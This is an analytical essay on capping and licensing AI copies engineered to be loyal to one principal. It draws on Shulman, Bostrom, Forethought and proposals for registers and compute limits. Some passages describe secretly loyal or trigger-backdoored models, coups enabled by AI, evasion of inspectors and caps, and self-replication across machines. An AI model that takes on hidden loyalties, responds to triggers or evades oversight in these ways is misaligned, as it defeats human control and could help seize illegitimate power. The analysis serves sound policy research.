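# Caps and licences for digital minds engineered to be loyal

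## What loyal copies are and why their number matters

Caps and licences for loyal copies are rules for a society in which software can do the work of a mind. A cap limits how many copies of such software one person, firm or state may run in its own service. A licence governs who may build software that serves a single master. Writers on artificial intelligence have only outlined such rules, so anyone who wants to know how they might work has to borrow from older law on monopolies, campaign money and firearms.

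A *digital mind* is a software system that does the work of a mind and may have moral status, meaning that its interests may matter for its own sake. The term covers whole brain emulations, which are software models that mimic a person's brain closely enough to stand in for that person. Nobody has built one yet. It also covers AI systems trained on data, including the agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. The case for limits does not depend on either kind being conscious.

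A digital mind is stored as a file, and a *copy* is one running instance of it. Many copies can run at once from the same file, and they are identical when they start. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) contrasts this with human reproduction. Given the hardware, exact copying is quick and easy, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. When somebody deletes a digital mind, a fully formed replacement can start immediately, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant.

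The *principal* is the person, firm or state whose interests a copy serves. A copy can have more than one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It gives Claude three principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the people who use those products.

*Loyalty engineering* means deliberately shaping a digital mind to put one particular principal's interests first, and a *loyal copy* is a copy made this way. An assistant can be helpful without being loyal in this sense, for example if it drafts a minister's letters but will not help the minister call off an election.

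### A method for making loyalty stable

It is hard to ensure that subordinates are loyal, because a recruit's motives are hidden and can change after hiring. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way around both problems for brain emulations. Shulman wrote the short paper for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

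The principal first chooses a template, a saved state of an emulation whose motives and loyalties look promising. Every copy made from it starts with those motives and loyalties. The principal then runs many copies and studies them through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. A copy can take each test with no memory of the others. An employer can't test a human candidate this way, because after one staged betrayal the candidate will be on guard for the next. What the principal learns about one copy holds for all of them, at least at the start.

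Copies that keep working have different experiences, and their values could drift apart over time. Shulman proposes that the principal delete each copy after a limited time, before its values have drifted, and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

Most people would resist that treatment, so the method needs emulations that accept their own deletion for the sake of the group. Shulman called such groups superorganisms and thought that suitable candidates were already alive. He suggested that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects and commitments. He also cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey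 is weak support, as he partly conceded, because it covered only the case of a single successor, not that of a person who dies while their duplicates live on.

For AI systems that developers train from scratch, the obstacle may be smaller. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that AIs with "non-indexical" goals, meaning goals that don't refer to whoever holds them, can simply be copied to give a population of agents with identical motives. Two copies of a mind that wants wealth for a certain company would be allies, and neither would have much reason to object to being switched off if the company gained by it. If the original mind wanted wealth for itself, which is an indexical goal, the two copies would be rivals.

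Shulman thought that a state could run billions of loyal copies to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". There might be one copy for every other resident, enough for very detailed observation and regulation. He thought the same force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution, keep anyone from developing weapons of mass destruction, or impose a permanent tyranny. Two hostile states could also form joint inspection teams, with copies from each side, to police a treaty between them.

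All of this is theoretical, since nobody has run the procedure from end to end. The testing step looks the weakest, because it only shows how a copy behaves in situations that somebody thought to stage. Uniformity also helps an attacker. Bostrom and Shulman point out that when copies are exact, someone can experiment on one to find a psychological weakness and then exploit it in all of them. A fresh copy also lacks anything its predecessor learned on the job. The principal can save a new state after the learning, but that state is a new template, and somebody would have to test its loyalty again.

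Something like the replacement step already happens, but for a different reason. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an industry event in November where the engineer Clement Pang described Intent, a system for coordinating large numbers of AI agents. In Intent, a long-running agent can "retire": a fresh agent starts, the two share information, and the old one signs off. The aim is to avoid compaction, which condenses an agent's long working record into a shorter one. If the aim were to preserve loyalty, the handover would be a flaw, because whatever had shifted in the old agent could pass to the new one along with its notes.

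### The argument from dependence on human cooperation

A stable method for making loyalty would matter less if one principal could only ever have a few loyal servants. The worry about numbers comes from an old observation, that people at the top cannot do everything themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for that research organisation, contains the fullest modern version. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

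1. Rulers and owners depend on the work of many people, and those people can refuse.
2. Loyal copies can do the same work.
3. Loyal copies do not refuse.
4. So each additional loyal copy makes the principal less dependent on other people, and the principal's power grows with the number of copies.

The best-supported part of the argument is that rulers depend on other people. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on soldiers for military power, civil servants for administrative power, and the workforce for economic power. Askell and colleagues likewise note that seizing power illegitimately becomes difficult or impossible when enough soldiers, officials and citizens refuse to go along.

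But a small number can be enough. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes sufficed when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion is usually several hundred soldiers. So someone planning a coup would not need to replace a whole army with loyal copies, and a cap that looked strict relative to the size of the economy could still allow a force that would be dangerous in the right place.

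To carry out a coup of the kind that Forethought describes, copies would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as cyber attack, military planning and public administration, and control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought judged this far beyond the systems of the day, and added that open or secret loyalty becomes a serious danger only once institutions such as armies and ministries have put the systems to use. Agents have taken on much more desk work since then, so lack of ability is now less of an obstacle in analysis and administration, though it remains one in policing a street. Copies also need chips, electricity and repairs, and until machines handle those too, the people who do so keep some of their power to refuse.

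The claim that copies do not refuse is the one most open to doubt, because it depends entirely on their training. Forethought itself says that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms as well as orders. Anthropic's stated policy is close to the opposite of loyalty engineering. Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always required, and to refuse to help even when Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, says that this policy encourages refusal as well as permitting it, and likens it to the conscientious objection usually reserved for soldiers, doctors and pharmacists.

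A developer can abandon a policy of this kind. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models. The company also has specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and it concedes that Claude may not behave as the document describes. Developers may also come under pressure to build loyal systems. According to Forethought, leaders benefit from such systems even if they never think of a coup, and scrutiny tends to lapse in a crisis. Correct behaviour is hard to specify, since laws, instructions and moral norms conflict and leaders do have some legitimate authority. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training does not make clear which comes first. As a result, they will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances,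 even if nobody planned a private army.

Refusal by copies would also differ from refusal by people, and good training cannot fully remove the difference. Because soldiers have different histories, a plotter cannot be sure which of them will refuse. Copies of one file, in the same situation, will mostly refuse together or comply together, so whoever controls the training decides for all of them. The third step should therefore be that copies refuse only if somebody has built them to, and that person may be the principal. This is a good reason to regulate how copies are made loyal as well as how many loyal copies there are.

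The conclusion that a principal's power grows with the number of loyal copies is roughly right, but it has large exceptions. Growth can be uneven, since a hundred more copies may make no difference in a tax office but a very large one in a palace guard. Power also depends on how strong rivals are. Forethought argues that different actors could keep each other in check if everyone had the strongest systems, so one principal's lead over the rest is what matters.

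Capability can also substitute for numbers. In one route that Forethought describes, a small group with sole access to superior hacking tools takes over robots that the army already owns. In another, a few secretly loyal systems inside an AI company build the next generation and pass on their loyalty, until systems with the same hidden loyalty reach the armed forces. An inspector who counted openly loyal copies would notice neither plot in time. The argument from numbers is strongest where a leader openly replaces people, job by job, with copies that answer only to the leader.

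### Agents and moral status in late 2026

One principal has already run hundreds of copies. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research project in which Claude agents explored DNA data with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents at around 950. Working for a firm is a weaker condition than being loyal to it, and searching a database does not test whether an agent would put its employer above the law.

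Whether any such agent has moral status is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman report considerable disagreement about what would make a system conscious and what would give it moral status. They add that, on many popular accounts, some existing systems could have both to some degree. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on some views, a being can have moral status without being conscious. Askell and colleagues say they are uncertain whether Claude has moral status.

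A limit on numbers could make sense even if no digital mind has any moral status. The argument from dependence does not rest on what a copy feels. Shulman set aside the question of whether emulations have mental states at the start of his paper, because an emulation that functions like a human could take over almost any cognitive job either way. A police force of copies with no inner life could still arrest a journalist, and the human officers it replaced could no longer refuse to. On this reasoning, a cap would protect the human beings whom the copies could be used against.

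If some copies do have moral status, the replacement step would also be objectionable because it would end enormous numbers of short lives. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the idea that dying young is a large deprivation for a mind that could have lived long. The copies' agreement would not settle the matter, since Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when it has been engineered, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

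## Which limits have been proposed

Most published proposals would limit things related to the number of loyal copies, such as votes, military command or computing power. No known proposal sets a general maximum number of copies for each principal, though one may exist, most likely in the philosophical literature. Several proposals contain parts that a cap would need, and one draft US law would license AI agents on condition that they serve their users loyally.

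### Votes for mass-produced minds

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise, in a country with ten million voters, a firm could win any election by creating eleven million loyal copies, each with a vote. Modifying the rule might mean giving copies no vote, or one that counts for less, while regulation would prevent the firm from creating that many copies. They do not choose between the two options, and they offer all their propositions "very tentatively".

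Regulating the creation of copies is the only one of these options that would help against a ruler who no longer needs human cooperation. Changing who can vote would not help, because a loyal copy without a vote can still write propaganda or guard a ministry.

Bostrom and Shulman also give two reasons for regulating the creation of digital minds that are unrelated to loyalty. A state that guarantees everyone a basic income could not keep paying it if claimants multiplied as fast as software can be copied. And firms or states that make minds for profit may lack a parent's concern for them, so regulation would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. A rule adopted for either reason might also reduce the number of loyal copies.

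Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might also limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. They generally hold that how a mind came into existence makes no difference to its moral status, but they add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. If illegal copies cannot vote, there is less to gain from making them. However, this penalises the copies for what their maker did, which is hard to defend if they have moral status. It also presupposes a law against some kinds of replication, and Bostrom and Shulman do not say which kinds would be illegal.

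Punishing the copies would not deter them if they are willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest aiming sanctions at the creators of such minds, or at the group's goals. To find violations, society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital mind could do the inspecting, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection.

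### Command over military systems

Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous security and military forces only under the joint control of several groups in society. Forethought suggests how this could apply to a chain of command, with the central rule that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That limit depends on what the force could do, and Forethought gives no figure for it.

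One proposal describes two ways to limit a single commander's control over an army of autonomous weapons. The first keeps the ordinary hierarchy and gives each lower-ranking officer a small group of weapons. A general who wanted a large force would have to go through many human subordinates, and any of them could refuse. The second lets the weapons act as one coordinated force but requires several people to approve an order before it takes effect. Larger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court could have the power to veto unlawful orders.

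The version with small groups is closer to a cap on copies per principal, because each officer directly controls only a few machines. It works as long as the officers are people, but if the defence ministry replaced them with loyal copies, the general would command everything again. Both versions only divide the command, so the state can still own as many weapons as it can afford.

Forethought also says that militaries should buy from several providers, so that no provider could carry out a coup using only its own systems that it had tampered with. This precaution fails if all the providers use the same company's AI to design their weapons, so the AI used for design must also come from several developers. Davidson said on the podcast AXRP that having just two separate developers would bring much of the benefit. Each developer's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties, and one could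 control a robot while the other had the power to shut the robot down.

Forethought also wants a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on what a neural network has learned. Similar safeguards would apply to general-purpose robots if their owner could quickly convert them into a military force. Otherwise a principal could avoid the rule by describing its military robots as civilian ones.

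Forethought proposes that copies in government offices should obey the law and serve the official purposes of the institution, and should not work for a party or for a leader's private benefit. It does not limit how many copies a leader may direct, which is a serious gap if the leader is openly replacing officials. Forethought does propose a relative limit inside AI companies, where no team or small group of executives should have significantly more powerful AI research capabilities than anyone else, whether through better models or more computing power.

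Forethought proposes putting its rules into law, company policy and the contracts under which governments buy AI. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, so a rule in a contract is somewhat harder for a leader to remove. Forethought says it is very unsure which specific rules would work best.

### Ceilings on computing power and on agency

The most exact figures come from a plan with a different aim, which is to prevent the development of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard limits for governments to impose. Both are measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. All the computation that goes into a model's output would be capped at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which a system runs would be capped at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.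 Governments could adjust these starting values. Developers would have to report models above a hundredth of either limit (10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second).

These ceilings apply to each system and don't limit how many systems an owner can have, so a firm could run two thousand, each just below the limit. A single system could also hold a large workforce. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a system at the ceiling could run 100,000 copies at once, and if better software cut the requirement to a tenth, it could run a million. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that better algorithms may call for a lower limit or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

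The means of enforcement are more useful for capping copies than the ceilings themselves. Chips can contain security features that let them run only with permission. Under metered running, a regulator licenses a user for a certain amount of computation, and the user needs new permission when the allowance runs out. The regulator can turn the model off by withholding that permission. A speed limit would keep a model below a set rate, and a list of approved connections would stop chips from joining into larger clusters.

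A meter applies to a user, so it could limit a principal. A single allowance for all of a user's copies would restrict their number, speed and working hours together. The plan has no figure for such an allowance because its purpose is to keep control of dangerous models.

The plan also proposes tiered licences, ranging from simple notification to proof of safety before development begins. A system's tier would depend on its capability, regardless of whom it serves. Developers and operators of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would owe damages without proof of fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. A judge could also order them to stop.

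*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limits on how a system behaves. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how much it works without human oversight) and goal persistence (how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). These would be measured by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. "Agency sliders" would then adjust that activity until the probe showed the desired value on a scale from −1 to 1.

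With such a measure, policymakers could set a maximum level of agency and ban developing or deploying anything above it. They could also set separate limits for particular industries or uses. Boddy and Joseph do not give a value for the maximum, and they have not yet tested whether the sliders work.

Even if the sliders work, a low ceiling on agency might suit a would-be autocrat. A copy that has no firm preferences and asks for instructions at every step would score low on agency, and would probably be less likely to refuse an illegal order. Boddy and Joseph designed the ceiling for systems that escape their owners' control, but loyal copies are dangerous because they stay under that control.

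### Registers of copies and agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal design that includes the nearest thing to a limit on copies. Every AI agent would have an entry in an independent register, tied to a person or organisation responsible for it. If the agent copied itself, the copy would need its own entry beneath its parent's. Before an agent made a copy, software would check the request against a replication policy, which states how many copies the agent may make, to what depth, for what purpose and on which machines.

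Depth matters because copies can make copies. An agent allowed ten copies and a depth of two could have 110 descendants if every copy could also make ten, with ten in the first generation and a hundred in the second.

The organisation that deploys the agent writes the policy, including the number of copies allowed. Legislation would fix only the minimum requirements for registration, so a ministry that wanted a million loyal copies could write "one million". The register would give a regulator the reliable count that any cap needs, but somebody else would have to set the cap.

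One feature does restrain growth, by tying the size of the workforce partly to how much a human can supervise. Copies refer doubtful cases to the responsible person, and if they refer more than the permitted number, the system narrows what they may do or suspends further copying until that person has caught up. A principal could get round this limit by giving the copies such broad authority that few cases seemed doubtful.

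Banks, airlines and other members of the scheme would refuse to deal with unregistered copies, and the responsible person could be liable for what the copies did. Blycha and colleagues concede that the scheme does not prevent someone from copying an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, onto hardware outside it. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials, after the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. A bank's refusal would do little to hinder a copy whose principal already owned the chips and paid for the electricity.

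Other registration schemes deal less with quantity. Blycha and colleagues describe Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiered registration modelled on company law, with a surety bond at the top tier to back the agent's obligations. They also describe the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems, which records that a system exists and who provides it.

The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarises a draft US bill that would make loyalty a legal requirement. People could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, bank or manage accounts for them online. Only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, could act for them on large platforms. An agent would have to follow its user's directions and could not benefit itself at the user's expense, and nobody could waive these duties. The commission could deregister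 providers that repeatedly broke the rules, and each affected user would count as a separate violation.

The bill's summary mentions no limit on how many agents one person may appoint. Platforms could restrict the volume of an agent's requests or charge for the excess, but this is meant to prevent unreasonable traffic. The bill also leaves the commission to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government. It complicates the case for licensing loyalty as a danger, because consumers ought to get agents that put them first. A licensing rule would have to treat a shopper's assistant differently from a president's police force, although both serve one principal.

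### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Unit counted | Who is bound | Trigger | Number | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Shulman | Minds that reliably support a cause | Creators, and illegal copies | Mass production becomes possible | None | Less political power for illegal copies; measures against creators or group goals |
| Forethought | Military AI systems under one command | Any individual, including a head of state | Use of autonomous military systems | Fewer than a coup would need | No set penalty; contract terms and off-switches |
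| Keep the Future Human | Computation per model or system | Developers and operators | Reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Loss of permission to run, court orders, strict liability |
| Boddy and Joseph | Level of agency in one system | Developers and deployers | Level above the ceiling | None | Ban on further development or deployment |
| Blycha and colleagues | Copies made by a registered agent | The organisation that deploys it | Each act of copying | The deployer's choice | Refusal, suspension of copying, liability |
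| Office of Senator Warner | Registered agents and their providers | Providers | Access to a large platform | None | Deregistration; one violation per affected user |

*One Person, One Bot* (2025) would assign each citizen one AI agent as a political delegate, so that a country could return to direct democracy. The proposal doesn't limit other uses of AI. Keeping the number of delegates equal to the number of citizens would partly address the worry about mass-produced voters, but a rich citizen could still run a thousand other agents to lobby the delegates.

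A cap on loyal copies could combine the register from Blycha and colleagues, the meter from Keep the Future Human, and Forethought's principle that the limit applies to a person. Nobody appears to have published that combination. None of the three parts includes a test for loyalty, so the combined cap would restrict a hospital's scheduling agents as much as a president's guards.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) treat the number of agents as a source of power but do not propose a limit on it. They compare running many agents in parallel to directing a workforce, and they count quantity as an advantage separate from the quality of any one agent. They warn that caps on agent power could constrain innovation. Early intervention is difficult because so much is uncertain, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology may be entrenched. The paper leaves open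 how to protect people from "actors using vast numbers of agents".

Sharp and colleagues see more promise in a guaranteed minimum, which they call universal basic agency. Every citizen would have access to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others could run better ones or more of them. This would help someone contesting a bill or applying for a benefit, but it would be much less useful against a leader whose soldiers are all copies of loyal digital minds.

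## What to count as one copy

A law that allows a principal 1,000 copies must define one copy, and reasonable definitions give very different totals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 whose owner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model, while a group of small, cheap models probes the router. Three months later FBI agents visit, because at least one of these AIs has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen, and including the other models could bring the total to dozens.

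Defining a copy as "one running instance of a digital mind" is good enough for ordinary discussion, but an inspector can't use that definition to determine where one instance ends and the next begins.

### Stored models and machines

Stored models, the files that copies run from, are the easiest thing to count, but this count is nearly useless for a cap because a principal can run a million copies from one file. The count would also be forty for a laboratory that keeps forty old versions in its archive and runs none of them.

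Philosophers who ask which part of a chatbot might be a mind have mostly rejected the stored model too. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that he rules out the model because it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single character fits it.

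But Beckmann and Butlin also defend a view that comes close to counting models. A persona is a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On their model-persona view, a mind is the machinery inside a model that produces one persona, and that one mind is present on every server running the model. If training removed every persona but one, each model would have exactly one mind. Loyalty engineering aims at something similar, a single reliable character devoted to the principal. So a principal with a million loyal copies could cite this view to argue that they are all one mind.

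Beckmann and Butlin treat this as one of three serious candidates and do not choose among them. A cap should not depend on which candidate is right, because a million robots sharing one mind could still surround a parliament.

Counting the chips in a data centre would tell an inspector little about how many copies were running, because conversations and machines don't match up. A conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California in successive steps, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks how many minds such interwoven computations would produce if they would produce consciousness when run separately. Shiller finds two coherent answers, that a cluster of chips can host many interwoven minds or at most one, and no clear way to decide between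 them.

### Conversations

A better unit is what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, which is the model at work in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. They base their defence of this unit on how language models produce text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model retrieves information that it stored while processing the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, which is at least twenty times smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links, because each of the 80 layers has 8 attention heads that each reach back to 100 earlier tokens.

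The links are their reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion because little beyond the transcript connects one step to the next. Even if he is right, a regulator could hardly adopt his alternative. One of his candidates for a conscious subject is a single pass through the network, which yields one token, and nobody could enforce a limit on the number of passes.

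Some services switch models during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Counting virtual instances would add a new copy at the switch. Chalmers prefers the thread, which is the whole conversation including any change of model. The thread is also more convenient for a cap because it leaves one continuous record.

Threads can lie idle, though. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a chatbot does no computing between its reply and the user's next message, and many conversations are stalled but can restart. A cap on all existing threads would therefore include huge numbers of abandoned chats. If the cap covered only the threads active at any one moment, a principal could brief 100,000 loyal copies, pause them, and run whichever thousand were needed that day.

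Threads also vary in size. One may answer a single question while another runs a department for a month, so a principal near the limit could merge a hundred jobs into one long thread. A thread's character can change too. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which trigger words suddenly switched specially trained models to a malicious persona. A principal might use the same method to keep threads that behave like ordinary assistants until they receive a trigger word, and an inspector who counted only the openly loyal threads would undercount.

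### Agents with a goal, and the A-corp

Another possible unit is an agent that keeps one goal over time, regardless of which threads and models run it. An agent that manages a warehouse for a year would count once, even if it used thousands of threads.

Arbel and colleagues use *thick* identity to mean the ability to sort AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals. *Thin* identity only ties each action by an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are.

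Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they expect law to punish and reward AI agents directly. Owners can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does, so penalties on owners will not prevent every harm. But a penalty on an agent works only if it falls on the right one. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Whether the twins count as one agent or two therefore depends on how their goals fit together. They are two agents in the first case and one in the second.

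Counting copies that share a goal as one agent is sensible for liability, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap on loyal copies, because loyalty engineering is meant to produce copies that share a goal. A million copies that all want the president to stay in office, and don't mind which of them achieves it, would count as one agent, while a firm's thousand agents, each pursuing its own project, would count as a thousand. The cap would then be strictest for the copies least able to act together.

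Thick identity is also very hard to establish from outside. Agents work in swarms and cooperate with models from other companies. Their parts get replaced over time, and some agents exist for only a few minutes. A copy may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the full history as well. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably from its internal workings, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, which can be misleading.

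Arbel and colleagues propose to get around all this with the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.
2. A managing AI receives a private digital key. The public register holds the matching key, so that outsiders can check the A-corp's signature.
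3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks the permission before dealing with an AI. Whatever an AI does under the key is legally the A-corp's act, and investigators can trace it to the human owner.

These steps supply thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself, because the A-corp owns the money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue any goal. A manager that gives wide powers to an AI with different goals will soon lose those resources, so it has reason to choose carefully which AIs to empower. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

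This last part is a prediction that relies heavily on the comparison with human firms. Many firms have survived for decades with departments that work against each other, so the sorting could be slow.

The more immediate difficulty for a cap is that an A-corp is designed to work without anyone knowing how many AIs it contains. Arbel and colleagues regard this as a strength, and it is one for assigning liability. But a regulator would learn whose copies they were, not how many there were. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of good behaviour, but they don't say how to measure size.

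An owner might also set up many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this would happen on a large scale, because each one costs money to register and fund. They note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. However, AT&T has never faced a limit of 1,000 workers per subsidiary. If every A-corp could run 1,000 copies, an owner who wanted a million would need only a thousand A-corps, and might find the fees worth paying. A cap would need an *aggregation rule*, which counts copies held by a principal's subsidiaries, relatives and proxies as the principal's own.

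A cap mainly needs thin identity and a separate measure of quantity. Thick identity is useful when agents pursue goals their owners didn't choose. Loyal copies are designed to stay close to their principal's goals, so a penalty on the principal falls on the party responsible for what they do.

Secret loyalty is an exception. In the plot Forethought describes, which involves secretly loyal military robots, an ownership register would attribute the robots to the army. To attribute them to the right principal, a regulator would have to find out whose goals they serve, which is part of what thick identity involves. The regulator would not have to determine how many agents they are.

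### Effective labour

Suppose a regulator had an exact and undisputed count of a principal's copies. The count would still say little about how much work they could do, because copies can differ enormously in speed. A better measure is *effective labour*:

L = N × s × h × q

Here N is the number of copies, and s, h and q are their speed, working hours and quality of work, each relative to a human worker's. A thousand copies that matched a human worker on all three measures would give an L of 1,000.

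If the same principal, still at the limit of 1,000 copies, runs each one at 50 times human speed, L is 50,000, assuming human working hours and quality. Copies can also run all day, every day, which Forethought estimates is about five times a human's working hours. That raises L to about 250,000. If each copy's work is also twice as good as a human's, the principal has the labour of about half a million people while staying within the limit.

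The speed of 50 is an assumption made for the example. Forethought expects that advanced systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, which suggests a factor between 30 and 365, though some of that may come from working longer hours rather than thinking faster.

A law could cap L directly and let the principal choose the number of copies, their speed and their hours. If the limit were 1,000 human workers, and assuming ordinary quality, the principal could run at most four copies at 50 times human speed around the clock, or 1,000 copies at human speed for human hours.

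The formula is crude, because one fast copy can't always replace several slower ones, or the reverse. A guard who thinks 50 times faster than a human still can't watch 50 doors. But a single fast planner may beat 50 ordinary ones at a job where each step depends on the last. A copy that negotiates with people will spend most of its time waiting for replies. So s should measure how fast the copy gets the job done, which may be much slower than it can think.

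Quality is harder still because it varies from task to task. A copy that writes excellent software may be hopeless at calming a crowd. For some work, more copies can't make up for lower quality, since a thousand mediocre hackers may never find the flaw that one brilliant hacker would. A regulator would have to test quality separately for each occupation, and the principal would want its copies to do badly on the test. Speed and hours are easier to check because computers can log both. It would probably be best to start with a cap on N × s × h, the amount of human-speed working time, and to deal with quality through rules on particular dangerous abilities.

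In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) uses a similar product for a different purpose. Shiller multiplies the number of digital minds by their active hours per year and by a score for "mindedness", which covers five traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. Each trait gets one to three points. Shiller squares the total and divides it by 225, so the highest possible score is 1. Participants in simulations are among the most numerous minds in Shiller's projections, but after the weighting, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median case.

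That weighting would suit a cap meant to protect the copies themselves, but not one meant to protect people from a principal, because a loyal guard with no personality and no capacity to learn would score low and could still work as a guard.

### Computing power

If computing power is the unit, nobody has to decide where one mind ends and another begins. Shiller notes this advantage but adds that we then need some idea of what the numbers mean.

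The formula for effective labour makes the difficulty clearer. Let c be the computing power that one copy needs to work at human speed for human hours. If the need rises in proportion to speed and hours, the principal's total use is C = N × s × h × c, and so:

L = C × q / c

This is why a ceiling on a principal's total computing restricts the number of copies, their speed and their hours together. The principal gains nothing by running fewer copies faster. The ceiling does not limit q / c, the quality of work per unit of computing, which better software improves.

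Suppose the computing needed per copy halves each year. After five years it has fallen to 1/32, so a ceiling on total computing that once allowed 1,000 copies now allows 32,000. If the quality of each copy's work has also doubled, effective labour has grown 64 times. The yearly halving is an assumption rather than a forecast, but a slower rate would only delay the result. If the computing needed halved every two years, the ceiling would allow 32,000 copies after ten years.

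To compensate, the regulator could halve the ceiling each year as well. After five years the ceiling would be about 3 per cent of its starting value, and a principal still using the original software could run only 31 copies. The regulator would also need to know the current value of c, which developers have good reason to keep secret. A company that privately cut c to a tenth could run ten times as many copies as the regulator intended, without breaking any rule. This is especially worrying because Forethought lists the leaders of the most advanced AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

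Metering computing power would still help the regulator enforce a cap on working time. Principals could report the human-speed hours that their copies had worked, and the regulator could compare the reports with the meter readings. If a principal had used far more computing than the reported hours required, it would have to explain the difference. The regulator would need only a rough value of c to make this comparison, although a company that had secretly found a way to run copies on much less computing could still hide extra copies while the regulator's value was out of date.

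### How many copies there could be

Published estimates for 2030 run from a few million to ten billion, and much of that range comes from counting different things.

Forethought estimates that AI developers could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Its worked calculation gives 1 to 10 billion copies for a single AI project. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a human, they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers, more than all the people in work today. The calculation assumes that each copy needs no more computing than a human brain to do the same work. If copies needed a thousand times as much, the range would fall to 1 to 10 million copies.

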